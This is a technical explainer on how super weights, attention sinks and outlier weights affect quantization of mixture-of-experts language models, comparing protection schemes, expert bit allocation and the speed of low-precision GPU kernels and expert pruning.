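### Do the models fail because they lose their attention sinks?

Su and colleagues think so. They measured how much attention the first token lost in Qwen3-30B-A3B:

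$$D_{\text{sink}} = 1 - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{p'_h}{p_h}$$

Here, $H$ is the number of attention heads, $p_h$ is the attention that head $h$ gave the first token before the super experts were removed, and $p'_h$ is the attention it gave that token afterward. The decay was around 90% or higher across the layers. Wesel also found less attention on the first token after zeroing single weights in this model.

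Yu and colleagues found the opposite in a dense model, where the attention sinks persisted after they removed the super weight, even though the model no longer worked. Normalization may explain the difference. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%, whereas skipping all three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated it. In the earlier example, a 75% cut in the spike, from 1,000 to 250, lowers its normalized value only from 45.2 to 44.5, so the attention heads would receive almost the same input. Removing the spike completely would leave them without their constant target.

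Even so, the dense result shows that a model can collapse with its sinks intact. Losing the sinks probably contributes to Qwen3-30B-A3B's failure, but the experiments remove the massive activation and the experts' other outputs together, so they can't isolate that contribution.

Weakening attention sinks does not in itself harm a model. When Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly masked the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a dense model, its sinks weakened and its MMLU score rose slightly, from 53.77 to 54.32 (*A Single Layer to Explain Them All*).

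Su and colleagues offer a second explanation for the endless repetition. In Llama-3.2-1B, the internal features most closely linked to the super weights respond to the token that marks the end of a text, so the researchers infer that a model without super experts no longer detects where its text should end. Wesel's observations are evidence against this, because at ordinary settings the damaged Qwen3 model often ended its message immediately, and the probability of the end-of-message token had risen sharply.

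A network trained with massive activations depends on them, but that dependence comes from its design and training, and models can also learn to work without them. Sun and colleagues trained dense 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Adding a second normalization after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Sinks remained almost as common, falling from 46.0% to 44.7% on their measure, and perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.8. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot. A gate on the attention output halved the largest activations, while the change in sinks was no bigger than the variation between training runs. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the developers of LongCat-Flash, a large MoE model, added a training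 penalty against massive activations.

### Deleting a weight is not the same as rounding it

These experiments all delete weights or skip experts, so they show which parts a model depends on but don't measure how much quantization damages those parts. Zeroing changes a weight by 100%, whereas rounding usually changes a large weight by only a small fraction of its value. Modest changes may not matter much. When Yu and colleagues enlarged the super weight in Llama-7B by the factor that worked best, average accuracy rose only from 70.12 to 70.51.

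A model can depend heavily on one outlier and still tolerate low precision better than a model that depends on it less. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared the dense model Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, which has almost the same architecture but fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When they removed the most active element of the token vector in each model, LLaDA-8B's score on GSM8K problems fell from 83% to 0%, while Llama-3.1-8B lost only four points. Yet quantization to 3 bits with GPTQ caused a drop of 1.8% for LLaDA-8B and 64.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute LLaDA-8B's robustness to redundancy in the rest of its activations.

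## What does rounding do to outlier weights, and how are they protected?

Rounding usually leaves an outlier weight almost intact but distorts the ordinary weights around it, because the outlier sets the scale they share. Engineers can store outliers separately, rescale them or spread them out, but each method leaves some other part of the computation vulnerable to error.

### One outlier in a group

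Suppose the largest magnitude in a group of 128 weights is 0.07 and a symmetric 4-bit scheme uses the integers −7 to 7. The scale is 0.07 / 7 = 0.01, so rounding changes no weight by more than 0.005. If one of the weights is 1.4 instead, the scale becomes 1.4 / 7 = 0.2. The outlier is still exact, at 7 × 0.2, but the other 127 weights all round to zero because their magnitudes are below 0.1, half the scale.

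The alternative is to clip the outlier by keeping the scale at 0.01 and storing the outlier as 0.07, the largest value available. Its neighbours keep their precision, but the outlier loses 95% of its value, which for a super weight is almost the same as being deleted.

| Treatment | Scale | 1.4 becomes | 0.053 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, outlier sets the scale | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 bits, outlier clipped | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
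| 4 bits, outlier stored separately | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 8 bits, outlier sets the scale | 0.011 | 1.4 | 0.055 |

At 8 bits, the neighbours of an outlier are about as precise as they would be at 4 bits without it.

Clipping can severely damage a model. *LegoLM* (Bingham, 2026) replaced every weight in the dense model Mistral-7B with the nearest of 128 values shared by the whole model, which in effect clipped weights beyond the outermost values. Perplexity rose more than 11,000-fold. It rose by only 0.03% when the 1% of weights with the largest errors were left unchanged, which shows that a small fraction of badly represented weights caused the increase. Ordinary 4-bit rounding, in which the largest weight in each row sets the scale, raised perplexity by 18%, though the two schemes differ in more than their treatment of outliers.

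### Why the direction of the groups matters

The harm from losing an outlier's neighbours depends on the activations they multiply. In the down-projection matrix, each row holds the weights for one output, and each column holds the weights that multiply one input. Suppose a super weight of 1.4 multiplies an input of 1,000, giving 1,400, while the other inputs are about 1.

Weight-only schemes usually group weights along a row, so the super weight's neighbours multiply ordinary inputs. Zeroing a neighbour of 0.05 changes the output by only 0.05, and all of these changes go to the same output, which the super weight has already raised to 1,400. If the groups run down a column instead, every neighbour multiplies the input of 1,000. Zeroing a neighbour of 0.05 then changes an output by 50, and each of the 127 neighbours changes a different output.

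Row groups have a weakness too. The other weights in the super weight's column are in groups without an outlier, so their errors are at most 0.005. But the massive input multiplies these errors by 1,000, which can add an error of up to 5 to almost every output.

*Rethinking Channel Dimensions to Isolate Outliers for Low-bit Weight Quantization* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2023) recommends column groups for matrices that receive large activations, so that the weights multiplying those activations get their own scales. Rounding Llama-2-7B to 4 bits with row groups raised its perplexity from 8.79 to 9.22. Using column groups in the down-projections and in the attention matrices with large inputs lowered it to 9.09, which reversed 30% of the increase in negative log-likelihood. Using them everywhere gave 9.11, with an MMLU score slightly below that of row groups. Heo and colleagues therefore choose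 the direction for each matrix by testing both on calibration data. Column groups help when a column with large inputs contains only ordinary weights, but a super weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group.

In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the loss comes from one super-weight column in Llama-2-7B. They compared ordinary rounding with SeedLM, which regenerates each block of eight weights from a short random seed and a few coefficients.

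| Method | NLL increase | From the outlier column | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeedLM, blocks of 8 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| ordinary rounding, groups of 128 | 0.055 | 0.008 | 0.047 |

A single column accounts for 30% of the loss with SeedLM and 15% with ordinary rounding. The remaining loss is the same for both methods, so the whole difference between them comes from this column.

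Ren and colleagues attribute SeedLM's larger loss to the super weight's seven neighbours in its block. They argue that part of the super weight's value spreads to these near-zero weights, and that the massive activation amplifies the error. This would require blocks that run down the column, where all the weights multiply the same input. *SeedLM* (2024) defines blocks only as runs of contiguous weights, but in Ren and colleagues' formula, a block covers eight inputs in one row. The neighbours would then multiply other inputs, so errors in the super weight itself, or in other weights in its column, seem a likelier cause.

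### Keeping outliers at 16 bits

The most direct protection is to remove an outlier from its group, compute the scale from the remaining weights and store the outlier separately. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) describes a version that uses 16 bits for the outlier's value and 64 for its position. Storing the three critical weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B's super experts this way would take 30 bytes. Protecting 1% of all weights would add 0.8 bits per weight, making a 4-bit model a fifth larger. It would also leave rounding errors in the other 99% of weights, and *EasyQuant* (2024) reports that keeping 1% of weights at 16 bits did not close the gap to the original model.

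Storing only the super weight at 16 bits also leaves rounding errors in the rest of its column, which the massive activation multiplies. Ren and colleagues therefore keep whole columns at 16 bits. Four columns add only 0.00003 bits per weight in Llama-2-7B. *Float8@2bits* (2026) leaves entire layers unquantized if they contain super weights. This restored the expected quality with 8-bit integers, but usually helped less with 8-bit floating-point numbers because their levels are closer together near zero, so an outlier does less harm to small weights.

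LLM.int8(), a 2022 method, applies the same idea to activations and is the basis of the 8-bit mode in bitsandbytes. In the OLMoE test mentioned earlier, Sakthivel and colleagues varied the threshold above which this mode keeps a column of activations at 16 bits.

| Threshold | NLL increase | Jaccard drift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (most columns protected) | 0.0050 | 0.0476 |
| 6 (default) | 0.0031 | 0.0488 |
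| 12 | 0.0264 | 0.0498 |
| protection off | 0.0535 | 0.0517 |

Switching off the protection multiplied the quality loss by 17 compared with the default, but raised drift by only 6%. The unprotected 8-bit model's quality loss was more than half that of the 4-bit version. Outliers can therefore seriously reduce quality at 8 bits while barely changing which experts run. This test covers activations in one model, so it doesn't measure the damage rounding does around outlier weights.

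### Rescaling and rotating outliers

Mixed formats complicate the computation, so other methods change the numbers until a single low-precision format can hold them all. SmoothQuant, also from 2022, divides each input channel $j$ of the activations by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. Fu and colleagues give the formula as

$$s_j = \frac{\max|x_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

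where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. Before rounding, the layer's output stays the same.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an ordinary channel with activations up to 1 and weights up to 0.25 has a factor of 2, and both maxima become 0.5. A channel with the same weights but activations up to 100 has a factor of 20, and both maxima become 5. Its largest activation is now 10 times the ordinary maximum instead of 100 times, but its largest weight has also become 10 times the ordinary maximum.

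Dividing the activation and multiplying the weight by the same factor fails when both are extreme, as they are in a super expert. For an activation of 1,000 and a weight of 1.4, the factor is 26.7 and both become 37. This scaling raises the super weight from 5.6 times the ordinary maximum to 75 times.

AWQ (2023), a weight-only quantization method, enlarges the weights that multiply large activations before rounding them, then scales down the activations to compensate. Doubling a weight halves its effective rounding error if the group's scale stays the same. But if the weight is already the largest in its group, doubling it also doubles the scale for the whole group.

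QuaRot (2024) instead rotates the activations and weights. For any rotation matrix $Q$, $(WQ^{\top})(Qx) = Wx$, so the output is unchanged before rounding. The rotation preserves the length of the vector but spreads a large value across its elements. A value of 1,000 in a vector of 2,048 elements can become 2,048 values of about 22, since $1{,}000/\sqrt{2{,}048} \approx 22$. But a symmetric 4-bit scale must then be more than 3, which is still too coarse to preserve the other activations if they were around 1.

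*OffQ* (2026) addresses this remaining problem by concentrating the outlier in one channel and then spreading it as an offset that is constant within each group. Quantization can subtract this offset. For example, if all the values in a group lie between 21 and 23, the 16 levels of a 4-bit format only need to cover a range of 2.

Other recent work builds on small blocks, which limit how many neighbours one outlier can damage. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, uses blocks of 32 numbers, and NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) notes that an outlier still dominates the scale of its block, and describes adding a more precise scale over a larger area. *OCGQuant* (2026) reorders the channels so that an outlier shares its NVFP4 block with 15 channels whose activations are small. These channels contribute little, so rounding them coarsely should do little harm. *OSC*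 (2026) reports near-optimal accuracy with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) from protecting only the channel in each group where outliers occur most often, which also keeps the memory layout regular.

### One scaling vector for many experts

In a dense model, the normalization before a feed-forward block can absorb the division by $s_j$, so smoothing adds no overhead at run time. In an MoE layer, each expert needs its own scaling vector because it has different weights and receives different tokens, but the normalization can absorb only one vector. Separate vectors would require extra divisions for every selected expert after routing.

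Fu and colleagues therefore combine the vectors. If $s_j^{(i)}$ is the factor that expert $i$ needs for channel $j$, and $s_j^{\text{router}}$ is the factor the router needs, they use

$$\bar{s}_j = \max\left(\max_i s_j^{(i)},\; s_j^{\text{router}}\right)$$

The router reads the same activations as the experts, so its weights need the matching multiplication too. Its logits are then unchanged before rounding.

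Smoothing alone raised average accuracy at W3A4 from 63.30 to 65.42 on OLMoE and from 62.75 to 63.67 on DeepSeek-MoE-16B. The maximum suppresses outliers for every expert but enlarges some experts' weights more than necessary. Fu and colleagues also tried weighting the experts by how often they run or by their router scores. At W4A4, the maximum was best on OLMoE, router scores on DeepSeek-MoE-16B and frequency on Mixtral.

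With 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W2A4), the full method lowered Mixtral's perplexity from 7,626 to 21.94, compared with 3.84 for the original model. Average accuracy was 53.40, against the original's 76.58. The method uses one scale for each output channel instead of one for each smaller group of weights, so a single outlier can make the rounding coarser for an entire row of weights.

### Experts that see little calibration text

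Methods such as GPTQ rely on calibration text, but each expert receives only the tokens its router sends it. Fu and colleagues start with 128 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 524,288 tokens in total. On OLMoE, where each token uses 8 of 64 experts, an expert receives 65,536 tokens on average, but rarely used experts receive far fewer.

The calibration problem has no unique solution when an expert receives too few tokens. Each token vector in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 elements, so if an expert receives fewer than 2,048 tokens during calibration, its input weights can change in some directions without affecting the measured error. Those changes may still affect the expert's output on new text.

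Fu and colleagues add text until every expert has received at least twice the average number of tokens. They use the extra text only to calibrate the experts. In the last layer of OLMoE, this balancing reduced the average error in the down-projections by 19% and lowered the error in 56 of the 64 experts. But balancing alone at W3A4 raised average accuracy by only 0.35 points on OLMoE and 0.11 on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, possibly because rarely used experts process few of the tokens in these tests.

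More text did not always raise the score. At W4A4, OLMoE scored 66.69 without balancing, 67.78 with the minimum set to twice the average, and 67.32 with it set to eight times the average. These differences are small enough that some may be due to chance.

Balanced calibration also doesn't guarantee a stable result. MoEQuant, an earlier method, generates its own calibration text to balance the load across experts. In Fu and colleagues' comparison on DeepSeek-MoE-16B at 3 bits, its GPTQ version had a perplexity of 7.55, but its AWQ version reached 5,100.

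### Giving some experts more bits

Rounding also affects some experts more than others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation*, found larger relative errors in experts whose weights have high kurtosis, a measure of how heavily a distribution depends on extreme values. An engineer with a fixed amount of memory can therefore use more bits for experts that are important or sensitive to rounding, and fewer for the rest.

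One way to choose bit widths is to give more bits to the experts that are used most heavily. The Mixture Compressor, described and extended in *MC#* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), runs calibration text through the model and records how often each expert runs and how large its gating weights are. It also measures the error each expert would have at each bit width. An optimization program then finds the allocation with the lowest total weighted error for a given average bit width. *MC#* calls this step PMQ.

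Chowdhury and colleagues argue that rarely used experts can need more bits. They rank experts by how much the length of each expert's router row, $\lVert w_i \rVert$, grew during training, and give higher precision to those whose rows grew least. For released models whose starting weights are unavailable, they use the final length, because router weights usually start close to zero.

Their theorem supports this rule in a simplified setting. A network with one MoE layer sorts token sequences into two classes, and one token in each sequence determines the class. Some of these tokens are common, and others appear in only a fraction $\alpha$ of sequences, where $\alpha$ is less than 1/4. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that experts for rare tokens develop smaller router rows and weaker activations, so the same rounding noise is more likely to flip their answers. Experts for common tokens can use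 about

$$\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

fewer bits without causing any classification errors. When $\alpha$ is 0.2, the saving is 2 bits. The proof assumes that experts have similar weight variances and choose their tokens, whereas in Mixtral tokens choose their experts. It therefore motivates the rule but does not guarantee that it works in Mixtral.

A correction for weight variance was essential in practice. For each expert, Chowdhury and colleagues find the neuron in the first weight matrix whose weights vary most. If that neuron's variance is at least three times the corresponding variance for a higher-ranked expert, they move the more variable expert above the other. This moved 11 of the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B.

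| Ranking in Mixtral 8x7B, average of 2.5 bits | Accuracy with 2 and 3 bits | Accuracy with 1, 2 and 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| router length only | 67.01 | 49.78 |
| variance only | 66.01 | 67.90 |
| both | 67.17 | 68.38 |

When 1-bit experts were allowed, ranking experts by router length alone scored 54.23 even at an average of 2.75 bits, below the 58.73 of a model with 2 bits for every expert. Ranking by variance alone came within half a point of the full method at 2.5 bits, so most of the benefit in that setting came from keeping a few fragile experts out of the 1-bit group.

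Chowdhury and colleagues compared their full method with PMQ on two sizes of Mixtral, rounding everything outside the experts to 3 bits. The scores are averages over eight tests.

| Average bits per expert weight | 8x7B, router rule | 8x7B, PMQ | 8x22B, router rule | 8x22B, PMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 68.38 | 67.53 | 60.10 | 60.69 |
| 2.25 | 65.79 | 65.16 | 59.17 | 55.35 |
| 2.0 | 62.56 | 62.83 | 55.34 | 54.80 |
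| 1.75 | 58.95 | 60.53 | 51.44 | 47.87 |

Both methods clearly beat uniform 2-bit quantization, which scored 58.73 on the smaller model and 36.53 on the larger one. Neither consistently beats the other. They differ by 3.8 points on the larger model at 2.25 bits, mostly because of one test, BoolQ, on which PMQ scored 55.14 there but 69.48 with fewer bits. The router rule takes much less compute to apply, since it only requires sorting the experts. PMQ took 37 minutes and 110 GB of GPU memory for the smaller model.

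Both allocations are fixed before the model runs. *MatMoE* (2026) criticizes this approach because the best precision can change from token to token, and proposes adjusting the precision during inference. Liu and colleagues similarly store a correction for each expert's rounding error. They approximate the error matrix as a product $UV$ of two thin matrices, which are larger for experts with high kurtosis. For Mixtral 8x7B, these corrections add only about 0.03 bits per weight.

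During inference, the software applies the correction only to the highest-scoring expert for each token. At 2 bits, this raised Mixtral 8x7B's average accuracy by 8.24 points over HQQ, a rounding method that needs no calibration data. DeepSeek-MoE-16B gained only 2.30 points, even though Liu and colleagues corrected three experts per token. DeepSeek's router divides the weight more evenly among experts, so correcting a few of them repairs less of the output.

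### Does rounding break the super experts?

No published experiment appears to quantize only the super experts and leave the rest of the model at 16 bits. Su and colleagues write that compressing these experts destroys the attention sinks, but in the experiments described earlier they skipped these experts entirely.

The arithmetic suggests that rounding does much less harm than skipping. If the super weight is the largest in its group, symmetric rounding reproduces it exactly. When weights are grouped by row, the lost neighbours of Qwen3-30B-A3B's super weights affect only the element that holds the massive activation, which is already enormous. Rounding errors elsewhere in the super weight's column are more dangerous because the same large input multiplies them.

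A layer test by Sakthivel and colleagues hints that such damage occurs. Quantizing the first two layers of OLMoE to 4 bits raised NLL by 0.0168, the first four by 0.0791 and all 16 by 0.0866. The third and fourth layers therefore accounted for 72% of the total increase. Massive activations typically form in early layers, so damage to a super expert could explain this jump. But Sakthivel and colleagues did not look for super experts, and they also quantized the attention blocks in those layers.

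Storing Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts at 16 bits instead of 4 would add 21 MB, or 0.14% of the model. This increase is small enough to justify the precaution even without a direct test. An engineer who allocates bits by how often experts run may need to exempt these three explicitly, because their critical computation occurs on the first token of each text.

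## What do low-precision kernels and dequantization cost?

Storing weights in 4 bits can make a model almost four times as fast or slightly slower, depending on how many tokens the GPU processes at once and how efficiently the software converts the weights back. Expert pruning adds no conversion step, but with efficient software it should speed up the expert layers only when the GPU processes a moderate number of tokens at once. One study measured a 37% reduction in latency for single requests, but this probably reflects overhead in the study's software.

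### From packed integers to a product

A kernel is a program that the GPU runs as one job, such as multiplying a weight matrix by a batch of activations. The GPU reads the weights from its main memory into small, fast memories on the chip, and those closest to the arithmetic units are called registers. Tensor cores multiply blocks of numbers quickly. Slower general-purpose units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, do the remaining arithmetic, including dequantization.

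Frantar, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *MARLIN*, describe a widely used kernel for W4A16. It works in four steps:

1. Load the packed integers. Each thread reads 16 bytes, or 32 weights, so a group of 32 threads reads 1,024 weights with one instruction.
2. Unpack them. Ordinary conversion from integers to 16-bit floating-point numbers is slow, so the kernel inserts each 4-bit integer $q$ into the bit pattern for 1,024, which gives 1,024 + $q$. It then subtracts 1,032 to get a signed integer from −8 to 7. A stored 11 becomes 1,035 − 1,032 = 3.
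3. Apply the scale. With a scale of 0.1, the 3 becomes 0.3.
4. Multiply the restored weights by the 16-bit activations on the tensor cores.

While the tensor cores multiply one block of weights, the CUDA cores unpack the next and the memory system fetches later ones.

The restored weights stay in the registers. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) points out that writing them back to main memory would cancel the saving. A kernel that unpacks in the registers reads half a byte per weight. A program that dequantizes the whole matrix first reads half a byte, writes two bytes and later reads those two again, for a total of 4.5 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for an unquantized model.

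Some software still dequantizes in a separate step, including HQQ's 4-bit kernel. Duanmu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MxMoE*, tested this kernel on an MoE layer with 60 experts and found it considerably slower than the 16-bit version.

### When 4-bit weights stop being faster

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LiquidGEMM*, give a model of the time a kernel takes. For a batch small enough to process in one block, it is

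$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{b\,P}{8B},\;\; \frac{\alpha P}{C} + \frac{2MP}{F}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $b$ the bits per weight, $M$ the number of tokens and $B$ the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. $C$ and $F$ are the speeds of the CUDA cores and tensor cores, and $\alpha$ is the number of instructions needed to dequantize one weight. The left-hand term is the time to load the weights. The right-hand term is the time to dequantize and multiply them. Because loading and arithmetic overlap, the slower of the two determines the total.

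Quantization shortens loading time but adds arithmetic, so it helps only while loading is the slower part. Frantar and colleagues calculate this limit for Nvidia's A10 GPU, which performs about 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each token requires two operations per weight. A 4-bit weight is half a byte, so the chip can multiply one weight for 50 tokens while loading the next. A 16-bit weight takes four times as long to load, which leaves time for 200 tokens.

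If dequantization took no time, 4-bit weights should therefore give a speedup of four times for up to 50 tokens. The speedup should then shrink to 1.6 times (200/128) at 128 tokens and disappear at 200. Frantar and colleagues measured speedups close to these limits, about 3.9 times for batches of up to 16–32 tokens and 1.5 times at 128. For whole models running in vLLM, the best speedup was 2.8 times, at a batch size of 16.

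Other kernels and chips lose the advantage sooner. *MatGPTQ* (2026) reports slowdowns starting at about 32 tokens. In *LMDeploy Accelerates Mixed-Precision LLM Inference with TurboMind* (2025), a new 4-bit kernel was as fast as 16-bit multiplication at 64 tokens, but MARLIN was up to 20% slower. In *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), the advantage shrank at 64 tokens and was gone by 256. On Apple chips, multiplying for eight tokens took about five times as long as for one, although the kernel read the same weights both times.

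Even for a single request, fewer bits do not guarantee much more speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the time per token for the dense model Qwen-2.5-7B on an L4 GPU:

| Software | Bits per weight | Milliseconds per token | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| unquantized | 16 | 62.3 | 1 |
| bitsandbytes, NF4 | 4 | 59.4 | 1.05 |
| AWQ with the Marlin kernel | 4 | 45.2 | 1.38 |
| GPTQ with ExLlamaV2 | 4.25 | 17.4 | 3.59 |

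ExLlamaV2 came close to 3.76, the maximum its bit width allows. Its kernels suit the L4's generation of chips, whereas Frantar and colleagues designed Marlin for the previous generation. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) mentions a similar kernel, Machete, for the later Hopper generation.

### Why unpacking is slow

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *QServe* that dequantization added 20–90% to the running time of existing 4-bit methods. This is because dequantization runs on the GPU's CUDA cores, which are much slower than the tensor cores that multiply matrices. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, one CUDA-core operation takes as long as about 50 tensor-core operations on 4-bit integers.

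This gap can cancel the benefit of low-precision arithmetic. Atom, a W4A4 system, multiplies 4-bit integers on the tensor cores, but each group has its own scale, so the CUDA cores must convert every group's partial sum. On the dense model Llama-2-7B, Atom was 20–25% slower than W4A16 and W8A8.

Lin and colleagues chose W4A8 for their system, QServe. It unpacks 4-bit weights into 8-bit integers, multiplies them on the 8-bit tensor cores and applies each row's 16-bit scale at the end. On an A100, its maximum throughput was 1.2 to 2.4 times that of the best alternative in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software.

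Hu and colleagues tested QServe's kernel on a newer GPU, the H800, and found that it took nearly twice as long as W8A8 for batches of 128 tokens or more. QServe saves time by processing four 8-bit numbers together, but the chip has no single instruction for subtracting them safely, so each subtraction takes about a dozen simpler operations. Hu and colleagues changed the number format so that two instructions convert four weights, and their kernel was up to 2.9 times as fast as QServe's.

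### Many experts, few tokens each

In an MoE layer, the limits on batch size apply to each expert separately. If the router sends each of $M$ tokens to $k$ of $N$ experts and spreads them evenly, each expert receives $Mk/N$ tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts, so each expert receives one sixteenth as many tokens as a dense layer would. Deleting half the experts doubles the number of tokens each remaining expert receives.

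| Tokens in the batch | Tokens per expert, 128 experts | Tokens per expert, 64 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 8 |
| 512 | 32 | 64 |
| 8,192 | 512 | 1,024 |

On an A10, loading 4-bit weights takes longer than the arithmetic for up to 50 tokens, but a batch for this model would have to exceed 800 tokens before the arithmetic took longer. After pruning half the experts, the limit would be 400. MoE models can therefore benefit from 4-bit weights at batch sizes where dense models no longer do.

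Experiments by Duanmu and colleagues fit this pattern. They calculated that on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, W4A16 should be faster than W8A8 below 83 tokens per expert and slower above that. Lin and colleagues put this crossover at 78 tokens on an A100. Qwen1.5-MoE selects 4 of 60 experts for each token, so each expert receives an average of 34 tokens from a batch of 512 and 546 from a batch of 8,192. With 512 tokens, W4A16 was faster than W8A8 in every model Duanmu and colleagues tested. With 8,192, they compared only schemes that also round the activations, because at that size the speedup has to come from faster arithmetic.

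But routing is rarely even. On programming problems, some experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received more than ten times as many tokens as others. In the same batch, arithmetic can take longer than loading weights for busy experts and less time for the rest. Duanmu and colleagues therefore choose a format for each matrix based on how many tokens its expert receives and how sensitive the matrix is to rounding. At 512 tokens, a mixture averaging 4.25-bit weights and 15.5-bit activations was up to 25% faster than W4A16 on Qwen1.5-MoE. At 8,192 tokens, a mixture averaging 5 bits for both weights and activations was up to 29.4% faster than W8A8, with perplexity close to the original models'.

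### Batching experts with different bit widths

A GPU works on many blocks of a matrix multiplication at once, and an expert with only a few tokens may not have enough blocks to use the whole GPU. Efficient MoE software therefore runs all of a layer's experts in one kernel. The MoE version of Marlin that Duanmu and colleagues tested in vLLM ran the experts one after another, which left part of the GPU idle.

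Giving experts different bit widths, as the allocation methods described earlier do, makes this batching harder. Each format has its own best block size, but all blocks in a kernel must use the same number of threads and reserve the same amount of on-chip memory. A W4A16 block is much smaller than a W8A8 block, so it would leave much of this capacity unused. Duanmu and colleagues use the spare capacity by splitting the W4A16 sums into parts that the threads compute in parallel. They also start the longest blocks first so that all parts of the GPU finish at about the same time.

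A single general kernel for every format is simpler to write but runs slower. In a test with two versions of W4A4, the general kernel was 13% slower than a specialized one for weights with one scale per row, and 38% slower for weights with one scale per group of 128. The general kernel has to check the format as it runs, which prevents the compiler from optimizing the innermost loop. MxMoE avoids these checks by generating a kernel for each model from specialized parts.

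In the same test, W4A4 with groups of 128 ran at only 62% of the speed of W4A4 with one scale per row, even with specialized kernels. Small groups limit the damage from outlier weights, but on this hardware they make W4A4 slower.

### Formats that the chip multiplies directly

Hu and colleagues explain that tensor cores work best when weights and activations have the same format. In W8A8, the tensor cores can multiply the stored integers directly, and the CUDA cores apply the scales once at the end. Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend this to MXFP4 and NVFP4. Their tensor cores read the 4-bit numbers together with the scale of each small block, so kernels don't have to unpack the numbers or scale every group separately.

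The activations must then also be in a low-precision format, so the software has to round them as the model runs. If they stay at 16 bits, the kernel still has to convert the weights, even from NVFP4. Rounding the activations can also reduce quality, which may be why Solar-Open-100B's written answers degraded far more with NVFP4 than with W4A16 in Park and colleagues' experiments.

Older chips cannot use these formats directly, and support for 4-bit integers also varies. Atom runs slowly on the H800 because that chip's tensor cores do not multiply 4-bit integers. For formats without hardware support, *1-Bit Wonder* suggests dequantizing in a separate kernel when the batch is large, for example while the model processes a long prompt. The extra memory traffic then matters less because the GPU uses each dequantized weight for many tokens.

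### When starting kernels takes most of the time

The GPU also needs some time to start each kernel, however little work the kernel does. Sakthivel and colleagues timed an implementation of OLMoE that loops over 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so it makes about a thousand small launches one after another. Processing 128 tokens took 246.8 milliseconds and processing 4,096 took 383.4, so 32 times as many tokens took only 1.55 times as long.

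Memory traffic cannot explain such a slow start. The model's 7 billion weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits, and the A100 in this test can read 2,039 GB per second, so loading them all once takes about 7 milliseconds. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits would save about 5 of the 247 milliseconds. Faster kernels for other operations didn't help either. Sakthivel and colleagues wrote a normalization kernel that was 5.6 to 9 times as fast as the original on its own, but the whole model was no faster.

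They recommend combining the experts into one batched operation. Letting a compiler do this can make the model slower. When they changed PyTorch's settings so that the compiler could process the whole model without interruption, the model became up to three times slower, because the compiled code had to handle any number of tokens per expert.

Packing experts together can also stop bitsandbytes from quantizing them, and the software gives no error. When Sakthivel and colleagues loaded Qwen3-30B-A3B with packed experts, the software reported replacing no layers. They now use an older version and stop the run if any expert is still unquantized. The problem also shows in memory use, because this model's experts take up 58 GB at 16 bits and 14.5 GB at 4 bits.

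### Does pruning make a model faster?

Pruning leaves the number of active experts per token unchanged, so for a single request it should not reduce how much arithmetic the GPU does or how many weights it reads. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) found that deleting half the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did not speed up generation on a small computer with a memory bandwidth of about 273 GB per second. Using fewer bits did increase the pruned model's speed, from 61 tokens per second at 8 bits to 85 at 4 bits.

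Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found the opposite for Mixtral 8x7B. They ran it with 4-bit weights on one A100 and measured single-request generation:

| Experts per layer | Memory (GB) | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24.2 | 40.3 |
| 7 | 21.3 | 35.8 |
| 6 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
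| 5 | 15.4 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 25.2 |

Halving the number of experts cut latency by 37%, although each token still used two experts per layer. Janati and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced memory traffic, arguing that the tokens of a sequence are together routed to most of the experts, so the GPU reads fewer weights after pruning. But during single-request generation the model processes one token at a time, and a kernel that reads only the selected experts would read the same amount before and after pruning.

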